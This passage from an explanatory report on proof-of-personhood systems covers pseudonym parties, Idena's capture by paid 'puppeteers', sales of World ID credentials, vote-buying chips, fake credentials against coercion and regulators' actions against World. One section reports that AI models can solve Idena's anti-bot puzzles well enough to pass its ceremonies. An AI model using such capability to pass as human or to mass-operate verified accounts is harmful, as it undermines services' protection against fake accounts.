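Random groups make it hard for cheats to approve their own fake accounts. Suppose all votes have equal weight, all ten co-players vote, and honest players always reject a fake. If cheats control a tenth of the players, a fake account will win a majority about once every 7,000 weeks. If they control 40 percent, it will win one about once every six weeks. Thiolliere acknowledges that collusion remains possible and that the design needs simulation and adversarial testing.

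The game also relies on a person being unable to play convincingly in several groups at once, but software can do this. A gesture invented on the spot defeats a recording, but not a video generator that can copy what it sees, and a cheat could run a generator for every fake account. In 2020, Siddarth and colleagues thought online gatherings might be feasible for as long as realistic digital forgeries still looked slightly wrong to people. A system that depends on people noticing this has the same weakness as other behavioral tests.

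Recognized players can then use cryptography much like that described earlier, with a different nullifier for each service. For now, each person's key is hidden in a group of at most 255, which gives much less privacy than a group of a million would. If an account disappears just as the system suspends one member, an observer may be able to guess whose it was.

### Vouching among Linux developers

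Vouching works better in a community whose members already meet and have a reputation to lose. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already vouch for one another by signing each other's cryptographic keys, a system called a web of trust. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk scheduled for October 7 at a Linux conference in Prague, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) call this system outdated and say it neither scales nor protects privacy. Public signatures on keys can reveal who has met whom.

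Reed and colleagues propose letting developers prove their standing without revealing those relationships. The approach resembles the credentials Alice and Bob exchanged earlier. It was motivated partly by the XZ Utils attack, in which a contributor to a widely used program turned out to be malicious. They describe a working open-source implementation, which they consider ready for the kernel project to adopt.

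Unlike a social network, the kernel project has to know whether a contributor deserves access to important code. Colleagues who have worked with someone for years can help answer that. But their signatures would not prove that the contributor has only one identity, and an attacker could be a helpful colleague for a long time before attacking.

### One body in one place

A meeting in person can prevent double enrollment without asking anyone's name. Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties" for this in 2008. Borge and colleagues set out the procedure:

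1. Organizers announce the place, the date and a closing time. Each person creates a cryptographic key for that party alone.
2. People enter until the closing time. After that anyone may leave, but nobody may enter.
3. Those inside line up. Each organizer records each person's key and marks the person with an ink stamp.
4. People who have gone through the line enter a second room and cannot return to the first.
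5. The organizers publish a signed list of keys, along with a way to check the video that observers recorded.

The list must not contain more keys than there were people in the room, which anyone present can check. Borge and colleagues' design needs only one honest organizer, and attendees don't have to know who it is. People may hide their faces because the organizers count attendees without identifying them. Each token expires, so someone who loses their phone can get a new token at the next party without an issuer investigating the loss.

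If many towns hold parties, the parties must all close their doors at the same moment so that no one can attend one and then travel to another. Ford points out that noon in one place is 3 a.m. in another. He suggests varying the time from one event to the next, or dividing the world into three regions. Using regions would let a few determined people near a border collect two tokens.

Encointer, a project that organizes local digital currencies, puts a similar idea into practice. Members meet in small groups and confirm one another's presence on their phones, and those who attend receive an income in the local currency. Meetings take place at local solar noon, so nobody has to meet at 3 a.m. Noon moves west at about 1,670 kilometers an hour at the equator, too fast for anyone to attend one meeting and then reach another in time. None of Encointer's communities approaches the size of World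 ID, however.

Registering large numbers of people at meetings would be hard even if they were willing to come. If each person takes ten seconds to register, one line can handle 360 people an hour. Registering World ID's 18 million users in an hour would take 50,000 lines, each needing honest staff and guarded doors.

Dishonest organizers could also invent a party or inflate its attendance, then publish generated video of the crowd. This would let them create fake people in bulk, much like someone who had compromised an Orb. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from other towns to watch. Organizers wouldn't know which strangers were witnesses, so they would have to bribe or threaten nearly everyone they didn't recognize. This protects the count, but it adds travel costs to a system that already requires a lot of effort from its members.

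### Are documents and biometrics the wrong foundation?

Ford argues that the right to one vote in an online democracy should depend only on being a person, not on identity. Identity documents record details that differ between people, such as name, nationality and birthplace. They can also be lost, stolen or forged, and a person who loses one should not lose the right to take part.

Biometrics avoid some of these problems, but Ford objects that people cannot replace their eyes or fingerprints after a leak, and that attackers can target each scanner. He also doubts that biometrics can guarantee that each person registers only once. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a newcomer's iris would match about 10,000 others in India's Aadhaar system, which has enrolled more than a billion people. Aadhaar therefore combines two irises with ten fingerprints. Ford suggests that a fraudster could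 register mostly invented biometrics along with one real thumbprint. If anyone noticed that the thumbprint matched another record, the fraudster could claim the match was a coincidence.

He rated several approaches against his four standards:

| Approach | Inclusive | Equal | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Biometric identity | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
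| Social trust networks | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Pseudonym parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ford co-invented the only approach in the table with a perfect score, and he admits that the analysis is informal and subjective. The iris error rate he gives is also far higher than the one in 200 billion that Daugman had already reported. World splits iris codes among several parties, which weakens Ford's objection to a central database but not his point about compromised scanners.

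The practical reply to Ford is that a system cannot protect people who don't turn up. Siddarth and colleagues call the effort "a clear downside", because tokens expire, so people have to keep attending, and some live too far away. Someone with a 90 percent chance of making each monthly meeting has only a 28 percent chance of attending all twelve in a year. Ford compares a missed party to a missed election, but most people vote far less often than once a month, and they don't have to vote to keep a forum account.

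Ford suggests attaching parties to events that people already attend, such as concerts, which would help more in cities than in remote areas. Holding a passport takes much less effort, since many people visit an office once and don't have to return for ten years. A service that accepts passports can rely on that visit without organizing anything itself.

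## What happens when people sell, rent or lend their credentials?

When people sell, rent or lend their credentials, each account is still registered to a different real person, but one party can control many of them. A perfect iris scan or a well-guarded meeting would not prevent this, because both check people only when they enroll. The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain network that tested its members every few weeks. Less than three years after its launch, 23 operators controlled about 40 percent of its accounts.

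### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena launched in August 2019 to give every person one vote and an equal share of its cryptocurrency rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman tell its early history in *Compressed to 0* (2024). Like a pseudonym party, Idena relied on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, but its members met online.

Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment for a ceremony in which they had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story, such as someone mixing flour into dough and frying pancakes. Other members had made the puzzles from pairs of random words. An account had to pass four ceremonies to reach the highest status, and it lost its standing if its owner kept missing them. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few quick people could get two accounts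 through a ceremony, or very rarely three, but that nobody could manage hundreds alone.

The designers also tried to stop people from selling accounts. Idena locked up 20 percent of an account's earnings as a "stake", which the owner could withdraw only by closing the account. A buyer needed a copy of the account's secret key but couldn't be sure that the seller had deleted the original. According to Idena's *FAQ*, the seller could take the buyer's money, then close the account and collect the stake. Sellers stood to gain more by doing this with older accounts.

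Ohlhaver and colleagues found that these rules did discourage one-off sales. People who wanted many accounts hired the account holders instead.

### How the puppeteers took over

Idena members noticed that groups of accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one program held all their keys. People also made modified versions of Idena's software that hid the secret key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people who would attend ceremonies for pay in local currency, or find others to do so. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers, because they control accounts that other people have verified.

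The business was profitable because wages differ so much between countries. An account earned a median reward of $14 per ceremony for about 15 minutes of work. The median wage in Russia was about $2.18 an hour, so an operator who paid that rate would give the worker 55 cents and keep $13.45, before other costs. Nobody knows what most of the workers received. One Egyptian operator posted a video of participating children who may have thought they were playing a game.

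In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join pools openly. A pool could run one node (a program that helps maintain the blockchain and earns part of the rewards) for all its accounts, but the pool had only one vote. Idena intended this to reveal how many accounts each operator had, and to let members use an operator's services without handing over their keys.

It also made large pools more profitable. Let *c* be an account's reward from the ceremony, *m* its reward from running a node, *t* the cost of getting a person through the ceremony and *n* the cost of a node. An operator with *a* accounts previously made *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*). With a shared node, the profit became *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*, so an operator with 500 accounts saved the cost of 499 nodes.

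Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 percent of the network, while those in pools of more than 15 rose from 22 to 61 percent. The table shows how rewards and votes were divided by May 2022.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a pool of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

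Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In all of them, accounts joined or closed in batches and money flowed to the operator, which suggested that the operator had the members' secret keys. Transfers between pools showed that some shared an operator, leaving 23 separate entities. In May 2022 these 23 controlled at least about 40 percent of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of its rewards. Three of them controlled 19 percent of the accounts.

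The blockchain records are good evidence of who controlled the accounts, but they show little about what the account holders understood. Some may have knowingly left everything to an operator. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers whose operators had not paid them. Operators who controlled about 14 percent of accounts also confirmed that they paid people to attend.

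Nikulin, a founder of Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens. They have little obvious reason to exaggerate the takeover, but their financial interest is a reason for some caution about their claim that no bots got past the puzzles during this period.

The rule of one vote per pool limited the damage by leaving most of the votes with accounts outside the pools. The owners of those accounts voted to make rewards rise with an account's stake, though less than proportionally. The three largest networks of pools later collapsed, but Idena had also given up its goal of paying everyone equally.

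### Bots and people who act like bots

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks. A system has *de jure* resistance if it keeps out bots, so that a different human has verified each account. It has *de facto* resistance if it also keeps out people who act like bots, by following someone else's instructions without understanding or controlling what their accounts do. They say Idena achieved only *de jure* resistance.

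Keeping out puppets is harder because identifying them depends on knowing people's private arrangements. Suppose a grandmother lets her grandson run her account and splits the rewards with him, while a stranger gives a puppeteer the same control for a tiny wage. Both accounts send their earnings to someone else's wallet, so the blockchain records look alike. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that a rule against the bad arrangements could be enforced only by total surveillance or by controlling what people say to one another.

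They would prefer to give less weight to people who act together, and more to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. This would reduce a puppeteer's influence, but could also reduce the influence of a trade union whose members honestly agree.

### Do puppeteers still need people?

Idena's puppeteers hired people because software could not reliably solve the puzzles. AI models have since become good enough that they might replace those people. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI models on puzzles from Idena's early years. People had solved 95.3 percent of them, and guessing would have solved about half. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 77.9 percent when given another model's descriptions of the pictures. Combining the answers of 15 models raised the score to 85.2 percent.

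Idena requires members to score at least 60 percent in each two-minute session and 75 percent over their last ten. If errors are independent, a program that solves 85.2 percent of puzzles will get at least four out of six right about 95 percent of the time and will usually meet the ten-session requirement too. The experiment did not measure speed, and Idena began adding visual noise to its pictures in 2022 to make them harder for software. But the models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

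Idena still says in its FAQ that AI tools cannot solve these puzzles as well as people can. Human Passport, which scores evidence that its users are human, stopped accepting Idena accounts when it revised its scoring in January 2026, according to Human Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

If software can pass Idena's ceremonies, a puppeteer doesn't have to find or pay anyone, and Idena no longer resists even bots. Systems that enroll people in person don't have this problem, but their members can still sell the credentials they receive.

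### The market in verified accounts

A person who sells a World ID gives the buyer control of a credential that came from a unique human. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company behind World ID replied that the sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. This offers little reassurance to a website that relies on World ID, because a buyer needs only the credential to pose as another person.

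More recent offers are much cheaper. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that verified World accounts were being sold on a black market (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). A screenshot ZachXBT shared showed accounts on offer for as little as 50 cents (Traders Union, *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*). An advertisement does not prove that anyone bought a working account, and "verified" could refer to a selfie check instead of an iris scan. The two prices therefore don't establish that the price of a World ID fell by a factor of 60.

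People also sell accounts unrelated to proof of personhood. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and another that advertises accounts at PayPal, Stripe and Bank of America. Banks check customers' identity documents, so strict enrollment checks evidently do not stop people from offering accounts for sale.

### Making a purchase risky

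One way to discourage sales is to let the seller take the credential back. World said in 2023 that people could reclaim a World ID with a second scan at an Orb, according to The Block, but Ohlhaver and colleagues report that it had not introduced the second scan by December 2023. World had also changed its sign-up process and introduced QR codes that keep changing. It acknowledged that its precautions did not fully prevent sales.

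Buyers will pay less for a credential if they know the seller has the right to reclaim it and can cancel it later. Idena's stake has a similar effect. But the seller could also reclaim the credential and sell it again, and accounts the first buyer already opened could stay open, as with a stolen credential.

Repeated checks make a bought account less useful, because the buyer has to get the original person to come back. In Idena, the checks turned a single sale into a continuing job. The checks also take up honest people's time, since a half-hour session every one to three weeks adds up to 9 to 26 hours a year.

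A stake puts honest people's money at risk too. Idena members whose connection failed during the two minutes could fail the ceremony, and some could then lose their account and stake. Pool operators could also close their members' accounts and take the stakes, which gave puppeteers another source of income from money meant to discourage sales.

Each time someone uses a credential, a service could instead compare their face with the one recorded at enrollment. World has proposed doing this on the user's phone, with a zero-knowledge proof that the faces match. This would stop a buyer who has only the secret. But World concedes in its whitepaper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that nobody can fully trust the phone's software or camera. The buyer could use generated video, as in the selfie attacks described earlier. A puppeteer could also pay the real person to look into the camera. Frequent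 face checks would be a nuisance for everyone else.

Some people will rent out their credentials, and rate limits are meant to reduce what a renter gains. If a forum lets each person post five times a day, someone who wants to post 5,000 times a day needs 1,000 credentials. The limit also restricts honest members who want to post more often.

### Keys that the seller cannot take back

Stakes and reclaimed credentials deter buyers because the seller might cheat. A seller can remove that risk by putting the secret key in a sealed chip that uses it only as the buyer wishes. Suppose Lena sells her vote in an online election. She locks her key in a chip that will sign a ballot only for the buyer's candidate, and the chip proves this to the buyer, who no longer has to trust her. Researchers call this kind of automated vote-buying scheme a Dark DAO, after the "decentralized autonomous organizations"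 whose members vote on a blockchain.

Cryptographers have responded with proofs that a voter knows the key and is free to use it for anything. Earlier versions needed special hardware. *Human-Extractable ZK Proofs of Knowledge* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses CAPTCHAs instead. The voter must solve puzzles while constructing a zero-knowledge proof, and any human who sees the puzzles and the voter's queries can work out the secret key. A sealed chip that can't solve the puzzles has to show them to a person, who can then extract the key and use it freely. Yin and colleagues conclude that anyone who sells a vote this way exposes their key completely, which should deter them.

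The protocol's weakness is that it assumes only people can solve the puzzles. If an AI model can solve them inside the sealed system, no human has to see them and the key can stay inside. So the protocol would need CAPTCHAs that keep working, and few have worked for long.

Ohlhaver and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. Such a proof shows that someone has full use of the key, but not that they are the person who enrolled. Many of Idena's puppets never had their keys at all, so their operators could have passed the test without cheating on it.

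### Fake credentials for people under pressure

Some people give up their credentials because a spouse, employer or party official demands it and they cannot safely refuse. Meeting in person does not solve this by itself, since a boss could send 500 employees to a pseudonym party and collect their tokens at the door.

Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, propose giving people fake credentials along with their real one. After the doors close at an in-person event, each attendee gets a single-use ticket and takes it to a private booth, where a machine prints one real credential and as many fakes as the person wants. All of them appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count. The attendee can hand a fake to a boss who demands their credential and keep the real one hidden.

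The attendee can tell which credential is real from the order in which the machine prints the parts of each one. As with Schnorr's proof, a machine that has the challenge in advance can fake a convincing record. The machine has to commit itself before it receives the challenge when making a real credential, but it receives the challenge first when making a fake one. The finished papers look alike, so the attendee can't prove the order to anyone afterward. When the election ends, officials shuffle the encrypted ballots and discard those from fake credentials without revealing whose they were.

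In a user study, 96 percent of participants understood what fake credentials were for and 76 percent made at least one, but only 53 percent said they would make one in real life. About a quarter had experienced voter coercion or knew someone who had. Fake credentials also make votes harder to sell, because a buyer cannot tell them from real ones. But a willing seller can still hand over the real one, and buyers who deal with the same people repeatedly may trust them to do so.

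Fake credentials work much better for secret ballots than for ordinary accounts. A vote cast with a fake credential can be left out of the final count unnoticed, but a boss posting on a forum with one will see at once whether the post appears. A puppeteer would also notice if rewards like Idena's didn't arrive.

### Lending a credential to an AI agent

People also have legitimate reasons to let AI agents use their credentials. On March 17, 2026, World launched AgentKit, a set of tools that lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents, as Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with x402, a system developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents make payments.

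A World Foundation engineer argued in an interview with DL News that agents able to pay for themselves could easily buy up all the tickets to an event, so sellers need a limit for each person as well as payment. World later opened AgentKit to individual users and tested it with a sale of 500 hats, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Each verified person could buy one hat, however many agents they used.

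This would help in the earlier example, where a woman with arthritis and a scalper use the same agent to buy concert tickets. If the website allows two tickets per person, the woman's agent can buy hers, and the scalper's hundred agents can buy only two in total. To get more, the scalper has to obtain other people's credentials.

A proof from AgentKit is evidence that the agent is linked to a verified person. It does not show that the person is present when the agent acts or, by itself, that they approved a particular purchase. To check approval, the website would need to know the terms of the delegation, such as permission to buy two tickets for under $200 before Friday, and whether the person had since withdrawn it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra, 2026) describes verifiable delegation as an unresolved problem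 across the main types of digital identity system.

Delegation also makes renting harder to detect. Suppose Lena asks an agent to manage her account on a political forum, while her neighbor rents his credential to a puppeteer who runs the same agent. The forum receives a valid proof for each account and sees software posting from both. Before the forum allowed agents, it could treat constant automated activity as a sign that someone else had taken over an account. Now that activity is just as likely to come from a legitimate user's agent.

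## Who loses privacy or access when proof is required?

People who need to keep parts of their lives separate lose the most privacy when proof of personhood is required, and people who cannot enroll lose access. Enrolling can expose data from a person's eyes, face or passport, even if a well-designed credential reveals almost nothing about its holder to websites. A limit of one account per person also makes it easier for a government or employer to demand to see everything someone has done online.

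### Four ways to lose privacy

Suppose Lena writes about politics under a pseudonym and would lose her job if her employer found out. Her private information could get out in four ways:

- At enrollment: whoever controls the scanner or the app copies her iris images or her passport.
- Between services: two forums compare their records and work out that they have the same member.
- From the issuer: a thief, a dishonest employee or a court obtains the list of people who enrolled.
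- From Lena: somebody with power over her makes her unlock her phone and show every account.

With unlinkable credentials, the two forums cannot compare records to link Lena's accounts, and the issuer's list shows that she enrolled but not where she posts. But cryptography cannot protect a photograph that a dishonest scanner operator has already copied, or stop Lena from unlocking her phone under pressure.

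The fact that someone has enrolled in an iris system may itself be sensitive, and the system reveals it because it has to refuse anyone who is already enrolled. Police who took a detainee to an Orb, the device that scans irises for World ID, could learn from the refusal that she had a World ID, though not what she had done with it.

### Did people freely agree to be scanned?

Regulators that acted against World have mostly objected to how it enrolls people and what data it keeps afterward. Several decided that people had not freely agreed to a scan, because World rewarded them with its cryptocurrency, WLD.

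Kenya's case went furthest. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that World had obtained consent by offering its WLD token (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The court gave the companies seven days to delete all biometric data from Kenyan residents under the data protection commissioner's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, says the court also prohibited further collection. The commissioner later confirmed that the company had erased the data it gathered in 2023 (RegTech Africa, *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*).

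Brazil's data protection authority ordered World to stop paying for iris scans in January 2025. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered it to stop operating, after finding that the tokens it offered amounted to "undue influence". Colombia ordered World to shut down its local operation the same month. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the company appealed and lost, and that the order became final in July 2026.

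World responded to the Colombian order by saying that the authority had relied on outdated guidelines and technology. It also said that it stores no biometric data, that people confirm their consent several times, and that they can decline the tokens, as heise online's *Data protection violation* reports. But a person with little money may still agree because of the tokens, however many times they are asked to confirm.

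Employers could put more pressure on people to be scanned than an offer of free cryptocurrency does, because refusing a manager may affect an employee's career. World now sells a tool that marks participants in Zoom meetings as human, and its sales material offers to set up an Orb at the customer's office "so that any employee can verify their World ID". Torpey does not report that any firm has made scans compulsory. An employer that wants real consent would need to offer another way to join the meeting and keep managers from learning who chose it.

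### Was the scan necessary?

In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop operating in the city, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World had scanned 8,302 people there by then, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024). Torpey also lists action by authorities in Portugal and Indonesia.

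Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) had imposed an emergency ban two months earlier. Its *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* describes complaints that World had scanned minors and had not made clear that it was collecting biometric data. People who tried to withdraw consent were told to delete the app. One complainant found an online deletion form, but it required a code that always arrived after it had expired. The agency ordered World to stop scanning and to block the data it already had. It also noted that nobody had shown the project needed biometrics.

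World sued, accusing the agency of bypassing the European Union's normal procedures and spreading inaccurate claims (Biometric Update, *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court*). Spain's National Court refused to suspend the ban, holding that the public's interest in data protection outweighed the company's mainly economic interest (Audiencia Nacional, 2024).

The emergency powers allowed a ban of at most three months. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the agency that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It said it had published the Orb's hardware design, given users custody of their biometric data, and adopted a form of split computation that makes data anonymous once it leaves the Orb. It also planned to replace tokens in Spain with benefits such as digital subscriptions.

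The agency was not convinced, reasoning in AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) that a code used to check whether someone has enrolled before appears to be biometric data, no matter how the company stores it. It also questioned whether users control data that they can reach only through the company's app. It wanted the company to justify the scan and consider a method without biometrics. The agency warned of possible violations without finding that any had occurred, but the company postponed its return to Spain, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

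### Can an issuer forget an iris?

World promises one credential per person. Bavaria's data protection authority supervised it for the whole EU because its European headquarters was in Bavaria. In December 2024 the authority ordered World to delete data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis and to obtain explicit consent for some future processing. World said it would sue, according to BayLDA (2024).

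The full decision, BayLDA (2025), also reprimands World for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also covers the split shares that replaced those codes and requires World to let people have their data erased. Most of the main orders carry a €50,000 penalty if World disobeys. The deadlines begin only when the decision becomes final, so a court challenge can delay them.

World argued that iris codes are not personal data because it does not link them to a name or a World ID and can't reassemble the shares each code is split into. Whether that holds depends on what it means to identify someone. World does not need to know a user's name, but its system works only if it can recognize the user's eyes when they come back. World also argued that outsiders could not reproduce a code because they had neither the Orb's cameras nor its secret algorithm. That argument has become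 harder to defend now that World publishes iris-recognition software and the Orb's design.

World's practical objection is stronger. It said that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system, and that letting people erase their codes already had significant drawbacks. If World deletes Lena's code, it cannot tell that she has enrolled before, so she could escape a ban by enrolling again, much as she could by reporting a lost phone.

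An issuer could compromise by keeping the code for six months after someone cancels a credential. Lena could then start over at most twice a year, but her code would stay in the system for half a year after she asked to leave. This is probably good enough for a discussion forum, but a service that wants to ban someone for life would need an issuer that keeps the code permanently.

Issuers that rely on passports face the same conflict, because they must also keep a record of which passports people have used. Tokens from in-person meetings avoid this conflict because they expire.

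### One account and nothing to hold back

A credential could satisfy every regulator and still leave people with less privacy than they have now. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve many privacy problems. He argues that the remaining problem is the limit of one identity per person, which applies even when the proofs work perfectly.

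People who use pseudonyms usually have more than one account, such as one under their own name for family and colleagues and another for things they want to keep separate. This is easy today because an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts. Websites could give each holder several pseudonyms, but Buterin expects most to allow only one fixed pseudonym per person because that suits their business. Lena would then have one account on each social network and would have to choose between posting as herself and posting in secret.

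The limit also makes coercion more effective. If Lena's employer demands to see her account on a social network today, she can show a harmless one and keep another hidden. Under a strict limit, she has only one account, and the employer knows it. A government could demand the secret on her phone, which reveals her pseudonym everywhere. Buterin points out that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public.

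Adler and colleagues suggest allowing each person three unlinked accounts, which would protect Lena from a curious stranger. A fixed limit doesn't protect her from coercion, though, because someone who knows the limit can demand all three accounts.

Pseudonyms are easy to expose even without coercion. Thirty-three bits of information are enough to single out one person from everyone alive, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Learning that an anonymous writer lives in a particular city of a million people supplies about 13 of those bits. Writing style and posting times can supply more, and AI makes it easier to compare them across websites. Someone whose pseudonym has been exposed can open a new account today, but couldn't under a strict limit on accounts per person.

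A technical defense would require the website's help to compute each pseudonym, so that Lena could not prove on her own which account was hers. This makes it harder to force her to reveal all her accounts. But the website must then stay online and cooperate, and an official standing beside her can still tell her to log in.

### What would several issuers cost?

Buterin's remedy is many kinds of identity with no dominant issuer. One person might have a passport and a Google account, while another might have a World ID and friends who vouch for them. A coercer could not know how many identities a person has, so that person could plausibly deny having another.

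Buterin does not want identities to be so easy to get that rich people can buy unlimited influence. When votes depend on money, someone with ten times the resources gets ten times the votes and also has ten times as much at stake in the result, so their incentive to manipulate it is about 100 times as great. He therefore proposes, as an ideal, that *N* identities should cost *N*². If the first cost $1, five would cost $25 in total, which someone who really needs pseudonyms might be able to afford. A thousand would cost $1 million, compared with $1,000 at a flat price.

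No system can charge these prices directly without knowing that one person holds all thousand identities, which pseudonyms are meant to hide. Buterin concedes that the ideal is difficult to reach, but he thinks a mixture of issuers comes close because most people already have one or two forms of ID, and each additional one takes more effort to get.

That reasoning works for one person collecting identities for themselves, but much less well against a puppeteer, who can get the same cheap credential from many different people. Suppose a website accepts a passport credential that rents for $20 and a vouching credential that rents for $1. A puppeteer can rent a thousand vouching credentials for $1,000, so adding the second issuer cuts the price of the attack from $20,000 to $1,000. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* acknowledges that email addresses and social vouching are cheap but easy to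 forge in large numbers.

One approach, used by Human Passport, is to combine several weak signals into a score. This makes each fake account harder to create, but a newly arrived refugee with no passport and few online accounts would also score badly. Showing several credentials together also reveals more about the holder than showing one.

Like bounded credentials, Buterin's remedy suits forums better than elections. On a forum, the protection it gives people with good reasons to hide is probably worth some extra spam. An election would do better with its own strict credential that no other service can request, so that limiting each person to one vote doesn't end pseudonymity elsewhere.

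### Who cannot enroll?

Every method of enrollment leaves somebody out. Passports exclude stateless people and anyone who doesn't have one yet. They also depend on a cooperative government, as IPTF points out, and a refugee may have fled the only government that could issue one. Iris scans fail for people whose eyes are too badly injured to scan, and in-person meetings exclude those who can't travel.

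Most of these systems also assume that each person has their own phone. A woman who shares a phone with her husband may be able to enroll, but she cannot keep her credential from him. He could open her accounts or use the credential for accounts of his own. To protect her, an issuer would have to offer something she could keep separately, such as a card with its own PIN.

Rules that protect people can also exclude them. After the Spanish complaints about minors, World strengthened its age restrictions with in-person checks, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision*. This protects teenagers from being scanned, so a website for teenagers cannot require the scan. Colombia's shutdown order protects residents' data but leaves them with no Orb nearby. If foreign websites began to require an Orb scan, Colombians would have to travel abroad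 to get one or lose access to those sites.

A free credential can cost the poorest applicants several days' wages if they live far from where they have to enroll. Someone who lives ten minutes from an Orb or a passport office can enroll at lunchtime, but a farmworker who lives four hours away loses a day's pay and the bus fare, and may have to go back if the scanner is broken or a document is missing.

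Accepting several issuers reduces exclusion, but less so when the same people have trouble with each. Suppose 10 percent of people cannot use a document and 10 percent cannot use an Orb. If the two problems were unrelated, 1 percent could use neither. But poverty and remoteness contribute to both. If half of those without a usable document also cannot reach an Orb, 5 percent can use neither, or five million people in a country of 100 million. A third issuer would help most by seeking out those people instead of opening another office in the capital.

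### What happens after a wrong rejection?

As the earlier iris-matching calculation showed, a large system will sometimes mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled. The newcomer then needs a way to appeal, but good privacy protection makes the appeal harder to decide.

When a system wrongly matches a newcomer to an existing user, staff at an issuer that keeps photographs can compare the two and will often see at once that they are different people. Staff can't do this if the issuer keeps only split codes. World told BayLDA, the Bavarian authority, that it cannot recombine its shares to identify a user, so it presumably could not look up whose code had caused a false match either. The newcomer would have to supply something else, such as a passport or fingerprints, and so give up more privacy than the people the system had accepted. None of BayLDA's orders deals with this problem.

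An issuer could give the newcomer a temporary credential while it considers the appeal. Cheats would also appeal, so the issuer would have to make the credential expire quickly and limit the number of appeals. Services could also accept credentials from other issuers. Getting one of those might be faster than appealing, but only for people who qualify.

People may also struggle to exercise their legal rights. The Spanish complainant with the expired code had a right to erasure and a form for requesting it, but no working way to finish the request. The digital rights group epicenter.works argues that in many cases before data protection authorities, people have been unable in practice to obtain information, withdraw consent or have their data deleted. An appeals process with similar defects would leave a rejected person unable to challenge the decision.

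Websites make mistakes too, and these are more serious when each person can have only one account. Suppose a moderator wrongly bans Lena from a forum where she finds most of her work. Today she could open another account, but if the forum required a personhood credential, she could not. Adler and colleagues count the power to keep banned users out as a benefit, which it is when the ban is deserved. But a forum with this power ought to give people a proper hearing, which few needed when bans were easy to escape.

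### Which issuers would people accept?

World surveyed 21,000 people in Spain and found that 80 percent thought technologies like World ID were necessary, Biometric Update reports. The sample was large, but the company ran the survey itself, and people who think such technology is necessary may still refuse to let a private company scan their eyes.

The number of people enrolled with World is not a good measure of trust either, because the Kenyan and Philippine findings suggest that some people signed up to get the tokens. Sign-ups by employees would be similarly hard to interpret if their managers had asked them to enroll.

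A fairer test would offer people a choice between, say, a government document, an iris scan and vouching by acquaintances, with no payment for any of them. It would also need to include people who distrust all three. Participants' choices would probably depend on the service, since someone might willingly show a passport credential to a bank but not to a forum for people leaving a strict religious community.

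### Could poor people end up less trusted?

Even people who can enroll may not benefit equally. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might routinely sell their credentials to wealthy AI systems. Others might then see poor people as less authentic, even those who had never sold a credential. The researchers also imagine that online identities could become so hard to check that people trust only those they know offline, such as former schoolmates. A small, closed elite would then count as more authentic than everyone else.

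Idena's low-paid puppets and the reported sales of World IDs give some support to the first half of this prediction. Whether services would respond by distrusting whole groups is speculation, but they would have a motive. Suppose 2 percent of credentials from one region are rented out, compared with 0.2 percent elsewhere. A website that blocked the region would remove a disproportionate share of puppets, but 98 of every 100 people it blocked would be honest.

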